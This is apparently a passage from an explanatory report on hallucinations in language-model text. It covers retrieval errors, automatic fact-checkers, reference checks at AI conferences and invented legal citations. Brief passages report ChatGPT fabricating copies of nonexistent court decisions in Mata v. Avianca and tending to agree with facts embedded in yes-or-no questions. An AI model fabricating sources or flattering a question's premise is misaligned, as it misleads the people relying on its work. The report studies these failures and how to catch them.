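A rough calculation shows how these failures combine. Suppose that a search finds an adequate and correct passage for 85% of questions and the model misreads 3% of those. For the other 15%, the model invents an answer 60% of the time and otherwise declines. The error rate is:

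0.85 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.0255 + 0.09 = 0.1155

The system answers 94% of the questions and gives a wrong answer to about 11.6% of all questions, so about 12.3% of the answers a reader sees are wrong. Failed retrieval accounts for 9 of the 11.6 percentage points.

| Change to the example | Errors from failed retrieval | Errors from misreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
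| Misreading falls to 1.5% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 10.3% |
| Search succeeds for 92.5% of questions | 4.5% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| The model invents only 30% of the time | 4.5% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Misreading rises to 30% | 9.0% | 25.5% | 34.5% |

When a model reads well, better search and more abstention help far more than better reading. The last row is closer to the small base models, which missed at least a third of the answers in their passages. Better search would leave most of those models' errors in place. A tester should therefore measure search and reading separately, by recording for each wrong answer whether the passages contained what the model needed.

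Letting a system decide when to search adds another source of error. Yona and colleagues argue that such a system still needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty, to decide when to search and to weigh the results against what it learned in training. A base model in a pipeline that searches every time avoids the first problem, but the retrieved passages can still conflict with what it learned in training.

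### When the source is false

The calculation assumed that every adequate passage was also correct. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a sufficient context to contain a wrong answer, because a system in use has no reference answers to check it against. In their example of an answerable question, the sufficient passage places room 404 at CERN, the physics laboratory. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called the story a myth. A model that answers "CERN" has therefore repeated something false, even though it read the passage correctly.

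What a model learned in training sometimes protects it from a bad source. Cuconasu and colleagues cite studies in which researchers replaced the names in a passage and models still answered from their training. But the same tendency leads models to ignore a correct passage that updates an old fact. In both cases the passage conflicts with what the model learned, which makes the two hard for it to distinguish.

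In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 questions had no correct passage. Suppose two of those 15 come with a passage that states a false answer, and the model repeats it. The total error rate rises slightly, to about 12.4%. A perfect check that removed every answer the passages don't support would catch all the misreadings and inventions, and only about 2.4% of the remaining answers would be wrong. These would all be accurate reports of false sources, and finding them would require evidence from outside the passages.

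## Checking claims automatically after they are written

A checker that starts from the finished text can look for evidence anywhere, including in sources that contradict the passages the model was given. It also works on text that a base model generated without source passages.

### From a text to labelled claims

Most automatic checkers follow some version of this procedure:

1. Split the text into claims that each state one fact, and reword each claim so that it makes sense alone.
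2. Drop the claims that nobody could check, such as opinions.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Label each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined.
5. Correct or remove the claims that fail.

Suppose a base model writes this biography, which contains one invented detail:

> Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. In 1843 she published a translation of an article on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, with brilliant notes of her own. The Royal Society awarded her its Copley Medal in 1844.

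| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace was born in London. | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on Babbage's Analytical Engine. | The published translation | Supported |
| Ada Lovelace added her own notes to the translation. | The published translation | Supported |
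| The notes were brilliant. | – | Dropped as an opinion |
| The Royal Society awarded Ada Lovelace the Copley Medal in 1844. | List of winners, which gives Carlo Matteucci for 1844 | Contradicted |

The last label depends on which source the checker finds. The claim is undetermined if the checker finds only an encyclopedia entry that doesn't mention the medal, but contradicted if it finds the list of winners, because that list is complete.

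Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because true and false claims often share a sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Rewording claims to replace pronouns with names matters because a search for "awarded her its Copley Medal" could find a different woman. Removing a claim can also mean removing others that depend on it, such as a later description of the medal ceremony.

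Research on automated fact-checking also covers picking out the claims worth checking, looking for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, and writing a justification for the verdict (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026).

### How accurate the checkers are

FActScore is the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues paid people to check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Three post-trained systems wrote the biographies, so the scores serve only as a comparison for base models. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

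Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and puts them before a true-or-false prompt like the ones used for P(True). The best versions had average scores within two percentage points of the human ones, but errors on individual claims can cancel out in an average. A checker that wrongly rejects 20 true claims and wrongly accepts 20 false ones gets the average exactly right but mislabels 40 claims.

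For individual claims, Min and colleagues used F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 as a percentage. LLaMA 65B is a base model, so its rows are direct evidence of what a model without fine-tuning can do.

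| Checker | InstructGPT's text | ChatGPT's text | PerplexityAI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA 65B, from memory | 22.2 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA 65B with passages | 54.6 | 42.1 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 65B with passages and a second model | 80.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

When judging claims from memory, LLaMA 65B did far worse than a rule that flags every claim. Its lack of knowledge may not be the only reason. The prompt contained no solved examples, and an uncorrected bias towards answering "True" would also make the model flag too few claims.

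Passages helped, but LLaMA 65B still scored below the flag-everything rule on two of the three sets. Adding a second model helped much more. This model hides each token of the claim in turn and uses text from Wikipedia to estimate how likely that token is. The combined checker accepts a claim only if both models do. For example, checkers that used an instruction-tuned LLaMA model accepted the unsupported claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. The second model rejected it, using a passage that described him as a Canadian architect.

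Most of the remaining errors came from the search for evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT checker and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. The checker misjudged the claim despite having the right passage and no distracting text in only 3% of them.

Wikipedia has gaps. Of 30 claims about little-known people that it did not support, three turned out to be true when the researchers searched the wider web. In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed SAFE, a checker that looks up each claim with Google Search instead. According to *IUQ* (2026), they paired it with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics.

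*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches. Its counts of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. These correlations suggest that Wikipedia is an adequate substitute for comparing whole answers, but they don't show that the two checkers flag the same claims or that either checker is right.

### Finding the right evidence

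Newer models still make many mistakes when checking claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators labelled each claim using web pages from approved sources. The researchers tested six models under different conditions. All six were post-trained, so the results again serve as a comparison for base models.

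The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing scores 0.313.

| Evidence given with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444–0.490 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.458–0.624 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| Only the deciding passage | 0.691–0.752 | 0.770 | 0.753 |

The extracts always included the deciding passage if there was one, so the middle row measures whether a model can pick it out. A real search may not find that passage.

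Showing a checker the rest of the text can make its judgments worse. When one open model, LLM-jp-4, saw only a claim and the passage that settles it, it labelled 54% of claims as supported. When it also saw the question and the full answer, that figure rose to 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. The results for the two commercial models changed much less. At least for a weaker checker, it is safer to show each claim with only the passage that settles it.

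An overall score can also overstate accuracy on the most important claims. Given the full page, Sonnet 5 labelled 77% of supplementary claims correctly but only 67% of those that directly answered the question.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) measured how real searches affected accuracy on four sets of claims. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the open web, retrieved documents raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 31.0% to 52.6%. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with about 394,000 scientific abstracts, retrieved documents lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 28.2%, while random guessing scored 34.9%.

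The search often returned unhelpful documents because the informal posts share few words with the relevant abstracts. The accuracy without evidence is also suspect. A simple classifier that saw only the words of each claim reached 60.2%, and since it had no way to check facts, the wording of the claims must partly predict the labels.

When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with ones human annotators had selected, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across the four sets. They conclude that better search would help more than a better model. Their results also show that a checker's published accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on a new subject. SANCTUARY, a leading system, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims and 0.31 on ClimateCheck.

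### Checking from memory

A model can also check its own draft without outside evidence. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this on the base model LLaMA 65B, with solved examples in the prompts. The model writes a draft, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In the more successful versions, the model answers the questions in new prompts that leave out the draft, so it can't copy a mistake from it.

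In the paper's example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

For biographies, the best version raised the automatic FActScore from 55.9% to 71.4% and cut the average number of claims from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had roughly 8.8 supported claims instead of 9.3, and 3.5 unsupported ones instead of 7.3. On questions about people born in a given city, the version with the highest precision cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

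These results are good evidence that a base model can recognise some of its own false claims. But the method can't supply facts the model never learned. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, still scored higher on the rarest facts.

The form of the question also affects the results. Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results from open questions than from yes-or-no questions, and noticed in examples that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. Min and colleagues, using an instruction-tuned checker, got better results from yes-or-no questions. A generated open question such as "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" can have two correct answers, architect and vice president, so a true claim can look false if the checker gives the other answer. Open questions are therefore safest when only one answer is possible, as with a date of birth.

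*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that post-trained models reasoned worse when asked to review their answers and try again. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Accuracy rose only when the researchers used outside feedback, stopping the process once the model's answer matched the correct one.

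Differences between the two methods may explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues left the first answer in view and asked the model to look for problems, which may push a model to change a correct answer. Chain-of-Verification mostly asks for single facts, while a math problem takes several steps.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) later found more favourable evidence for self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they planted errors in models' written reasoning, and a range of models, including some not fine-tuned for long reasoning, corrected them. But models may detect planted errors more easily than their own.

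### Exact checkers

Ordinary software can check some claims definitively, without relying on a language model's judgement, but the check may not cover everything the reader wants to know.

A citation checker looks up a reference's title, authors and year in a library catalogue or a publisher's register. A match shows that the work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. A missing record is weaker evidence that the work doesn't exist, because no catalogue is complete. Checking only the format is weaker still. For example, the last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the others, but an invented number will have the right last digit about one time in ten.

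Real citations can be almost useless as evidence that a sentence is true. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. A person or a language model still has to read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence.

Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs. Huang and colleagues call this a "perfect verifier" when the task clearly specifies the intended behaviour, for example with tests. With tests, it is perfect only for the cases they cover. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024, but gives the wrong answer for 1900.

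A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, unless the checking software has a bug. But it doesn't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the English claim. For example, a mistranslation might add an assumption that no number satisfies. The theorem would then be easy to prove, but the proof wouldn't support the English claim.

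Exact checkers work even when the writer is unreliable. A user could sample hundreds of proofs from a base model and keep any that pass, even if nearly all of them fail.

### What a checker does to a thousand claims

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and a checker flags 85% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
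| Flagged | 170 | 80 | 250 | 68% |
| Passed | 30 | 720 | 750 | 4% |

A reader who keeps only the claims that pass the check cuts the share of false claims from 20% to 4%, but loses 80 true claims unless someone reviews the flagged ones.

The starting mix is realistic, since 21% of the claims that annotators could settle in the test by Niwa and colleagues were false. The checker is rather good, though, with an F1 of 76%. The best 2023 checker reached 65.8% on PerplexityAI's biographies, where about 18% of claims were unsupported, judging by the score for flagging every claim.

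The example also assumes that the checker can find evidence about every claim, but annotators in the study by Niwa and colleagues found too little evidence to settle 29% of claims. Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 claims concern rare facts for which the search finds nothing. Models make more errors about rare subjects, so suppose also that 120 of these 300 claims are false. The other 700 include 80 false claims, and the checker performs on them as before.

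| Treatment of the 300 undetermined claims | Claims passed | False claims passed | Share false | True claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass them | 870 | 132 | 15.2% | 62 |
| Flag them | 570 | 12 | 2.1% | 242 |

Passing the undetermined claims undoes most of the benefit of checking, while flagging them withholds 30% of the true claims. Showing them as a separate group is better. The reader then sees 570 passed claims (2.1% false), 130 flagged claims (52% false), and 300 undetermined claims (40% false).

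A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first version of the example, the checker missed 30 false claims. If a second checker has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, it misses only 15% of those 30. That leaves four or five false claims, or 0.7% of the claims passed, but the number of true claims flagged rises from 80 to 152. If both checkers rely on the same model's memory and miss the same claims, all 30 still get through.

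Real pairs of checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. Outside sources can share errors too, when one page copies another. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia sentence saying that a film had won its director several awards. The news article it cited did not support this, and a table on Wikipedia listed only one award.

If the checker in this example is the same base model that wrote the text, now given search results, the fall from 20% to 4% doesn't show that the model could tell accurate claims from fabricated ones without those results. A tester can measure how much the evidence helped by having the same model check the same claims without it. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, LLaMA 65B's F1 on ChatGPT's biographies was 20.0% from memory and 42.1% with passages, and it reached 67.1% with the second model,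 which also drew on Wikipedia. LLaMA's weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the outside evidence and the software that supplied it, while the base model compared each claim with the text it was given.

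## What human reviewers catch and miss

When a checker flags 250 claims out of 1,000, someone still has to decide what to do with them. A reviewer may judge a claim just by reading it, look for a source that settles it, or compare it with what they know as an expert, and each method catches different errors.

Most of the evidence comes from text written with post-trained models, so it serves as a comparison for base models. Reviewers of a base model's text do the same tasks but may face a different mix of errors.

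### Judging by reading alone

In 2023, Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and others by GPT-3. Participants said whether each tweet was true and whether a person or a model had written it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises the results as showing that participants could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those written by people. Their average score for recognising false tweets was 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The difference was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0032).

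These high scores may not carry over to other kinds of claims. People can often reject a false tweet about a subject they have heard of, but they have nothing to compare an invented birthday with. The result also may not apply to base models, because OpenAI offered both base and post-trained versions of GPT-3.

Kreps and colleagues found that readers rated news articles written by GPT-2, a base model, at least as credible as articles written by people. A base model can therefore write convincing news, but credibility ratings don't measure whether readers can pick out the false claims in an article.

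Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. If readers think an answer is 90% likely to be right and the model assigns it 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The study also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well readers and the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

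Readers tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. These gaps between confidence and accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Someone using a base model could try something similar by printing the share of repeated answers next to each claim, since that share is often well calibrated. These experiments did not test that approach.

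### Checking against sources

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for invalid references in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Their software searched for 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 whose titles had no close match. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand, with independent reviewers double-checking each one.

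Human reviewers confirmed that 739 of the 2,530 references the software flagged were invalid. They could not trace about 600 of these to any work, and the rest had wrong details. The other 1,791 flags were false alarms, so deleting every flagged reference would have removed more than two acceptable references for every invalid one. The checking was slow, at roughly 160 references per person.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used a similar method on 17,842 papers from three series of language-processing conferences. Software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and people confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 of them. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5% contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Single flags often came from errors in reading the PDF, which rarely occurred several times in one paper.

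Neither team measured how often its human checkers were wrong, which would require references already known to be real or invented. Both teams describe their counts as lower bounds because the software can miss an invented reference whose title resembles a real one.

A record of a work does not always prove that the work exists. Xu and colleagues describe a reference that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The journal's archive contains no such article, and the cited volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records for that year. The researchers suggest that the paper may be internal or restricted, but readers still can't use it to check a claim.

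### Expert reviewers and invented references

Conference reviewers are experts who judge papers mostly from what they know, so the invented references they let through are an unplanned test of that kind of review. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, three to five reviewers read each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, later scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and published a list of 100 invented references in 53 of them. Its staff confirmed each invented reference by hand.

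The NeurIPS board said the organisers had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, in a statement quoted by Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board added that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

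In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by their main fault. In 27, real details were mixed with false ones, which could result from careless formatting. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the 66 that matched no real work.

Ansari argues that the references escaped notice because each combined several kinds of deception, such as a plausible title with a working link to another paper. His evidence that every reference did this is weak, because his method assigned each one a second fault as well as a main one. Plausibility also can't explain why two of the references escaped notice, since they still contained unfinished text. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". An expert who read that line would surely have noticed, so it seems more likely that nobody read it.

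In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Adding reviewers helps little when they all skip the same step, just as adding a second automatic checker helps little when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Authors often skipped the check too. Of 94 respondents, 86 held authors mainly responsible for accurate references, but 39 admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. The sample is small, and people may understate their own carelessness.

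The published cases don't show what share of invented references experts miss, because they leave out the ones that reviewers caught. Reviewers for ACL 2026, another language-processing conference, caught many such references, and the organisers rejected those papers during review. A final check then found invented references in more than 100 accepted papers (ACL, 2026). Software flagged the references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed them. The organisers rejected these papers too, and later decided that their authors must use the normal resubmission process.

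Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The timing suggests that chat assistants are the main cause, but people also copied faulty references from one another before such tools existed. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an early draft of a different paper. A reference that appears in several papers may therefore come from a single faulty source.

### Invented cases in court

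Lawyers are responsible for checking the cases they cite, and their opponents have a strong reason to check them again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases. At least six of the cases did not exist. The airline's lawyers and the court exposed the fabrication by questioning the citations. The two lawyers first defended the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings.

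Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers are involved in 587. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. However, Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain fabrications that no one challenged.

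The software that courts identified was nearly always a chat assistant or another post-trained product. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. In about 57 of those, the tool was ChatGPT or a GPT model, and in others it was a product sold to lawyers. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that even legal research tools that retrieve documents produce false output 17% to 33% of the time.

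Judges can also fail to check. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts how a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge in October 2026. The judge had issued an order containing a nonexistent decision, made-up legislative text and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge's court said the draft should never have been issued.

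A correction needs checking too. Masnick reported in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (June 2026) that lawyers had replaced a brief containing invented cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon ruled that deleting fake cases was not enough when the legal claims they had supported remained in the text.

Looking up whether a case exists would miss many errors. An analysis of 3,609 errors, described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real ones and 20% as false quotations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to a suitable check:

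| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A search of court records |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court overturned the decision | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Expert knowledge is hardest to replace in the last row. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these flaws can be factually accurate and cite only real cases, so checking its sources would not reveal them.

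### Too much to check

Reviewers often don't have time to check everything. NeurIPS received 12,343 submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. The papers Sakai and colleagues studied had a median of 39 references, and about two-thirds of those with any flagged references had only one or two. The researchers add that reviewers often work on unfamiliar topics and may face penalties for late reviews.

These pressures could plausibly explain why reviewers skip checks, but they are not evidence of fatigue, which would make even reviewers who check every claim less accurate over time. An organisation can measure fatigue in its own reviewers by mixing in claims it knows to be false and comparing the share they catch early and late in a session. It needs dozens of these claims in each period, because the difference between catching nine out of ten and seven out of ten could easily be luck.

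The same test can measure whether reviewers trust fluent text too much. Half the reviewers see each false claim alone, and the other half see it with a long, confident explanation. If the second group accepts more false claims, the explanations are misleading them.

### A review procedure

The following procedure puts source checks first and leaves experts the questions that sources can't settle.

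1. Rank the claims by the chance that each is false multiplied by the harm it would do. In the thousand-claim example, 68% of flagged claims and 4% of passed claims are false. A passed claim therefore deserves the same priority as a flagged one if an error in it would do 17 times as much harm. A drug dose might qualify. Among claims of similar importance, start with exact details about little-known subjects and with documents that have several flags.
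2. Show the reviewer the claim without the model's explanation. The reviewer should know what the claim refers to, but does not need an argument for believing it.
3. Find the source independently, open it and compare the relevant passage with every part of the claim. Record where the passage is. A reference that merely looks right does not count as checked, and neither does a working link. In 33 of the NeurIPS references, Ansari found a link or identifier that led to a different paper. Asking the model that wrote the claim is no substitute either, as *Mata v. Avianca* shows.
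4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or undetermined. Send undetermined claims to an expert, and record it when the final decision rests on the expert's knowledge alone.
5. If a claim fails, recheck everything that depends on it. Treat any replacement text as new and unchecked.
6. Have one named person sign a record of which claims were checked, how, and by whom. The record should also list the claims that nobody checked.
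7. Audit a random sample of the claims that the software passed.

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the citations. One new court rule described by UNC Law Library also requires filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This specific statement is harder to sign carelessly than a general promise of accuracy, but *Mata v. Avianca* shows that people sign things they haven't checked.

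### The thousand claims after review

The automatic checker flagged 250 claims, 170 of them false, and passed 750, 30 of them false. If reviewers examine only the flagged claims, catch 90% of the false ones and restore all 80 true ones, they miss 17 false claims. Together with the 30 that the checker passed, that leaves 47 false claims among the 847 that remain, or 5.5%.

| Treatment | Claims reviewed | True claims kept | False claims kept | Share false |
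|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Delete everything flagged | 0 | 720 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Review flagged claims, catch 70% | 250 | 800 | 81 | 9.2% |
| Review flagged claims, catch 90% | 250 | 800 | 47 | 5.5% |
| Review all claims, catch 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 20 | 2.4% |

Reviewers would have to catch 98% of the false flagged claims to match the 4% left by deleting everything flagged. Review is therefore worthwhile mainly when the 80 true claims it restores are valuable. Deletion is better if a false claim could do serious harm and losing a true one would do little.

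Reviewing all 1,000 claims gives the best result in the table but takes four times as much work. The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay equally alert while reading the passed claims, of which only one in 25 is false.

Auditing a random sample is an easier way to estimate how many false claims the software passed. A sample of 75 of the 750 passed claims should contain about three false ones, though there is a 4% chance that it contains none. If the auditors find three, the true share of false claims among those passed could plausibly be from about 1% to 11%. A sample of 300 with 12 false claims would narrow that range to about 2% to 7%.

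The reviewers should not know which claims the software passed. One way to hide this is to mix the 75 sampled claims with the 250 flagged ones and give reviewers all 325 in random order. About half of the mixed set is false, so reviewers have no reason to assume that a claim is probably true.

An audit of this size measures errors but removes few of them. Deleting the three it finds would leave 44 false claims among 844, or 5.2%. The results are more useful for deciding what to check next. If all three concern dates of birth, for example, reviewers should check every date of birth among the other 675 passed claims.
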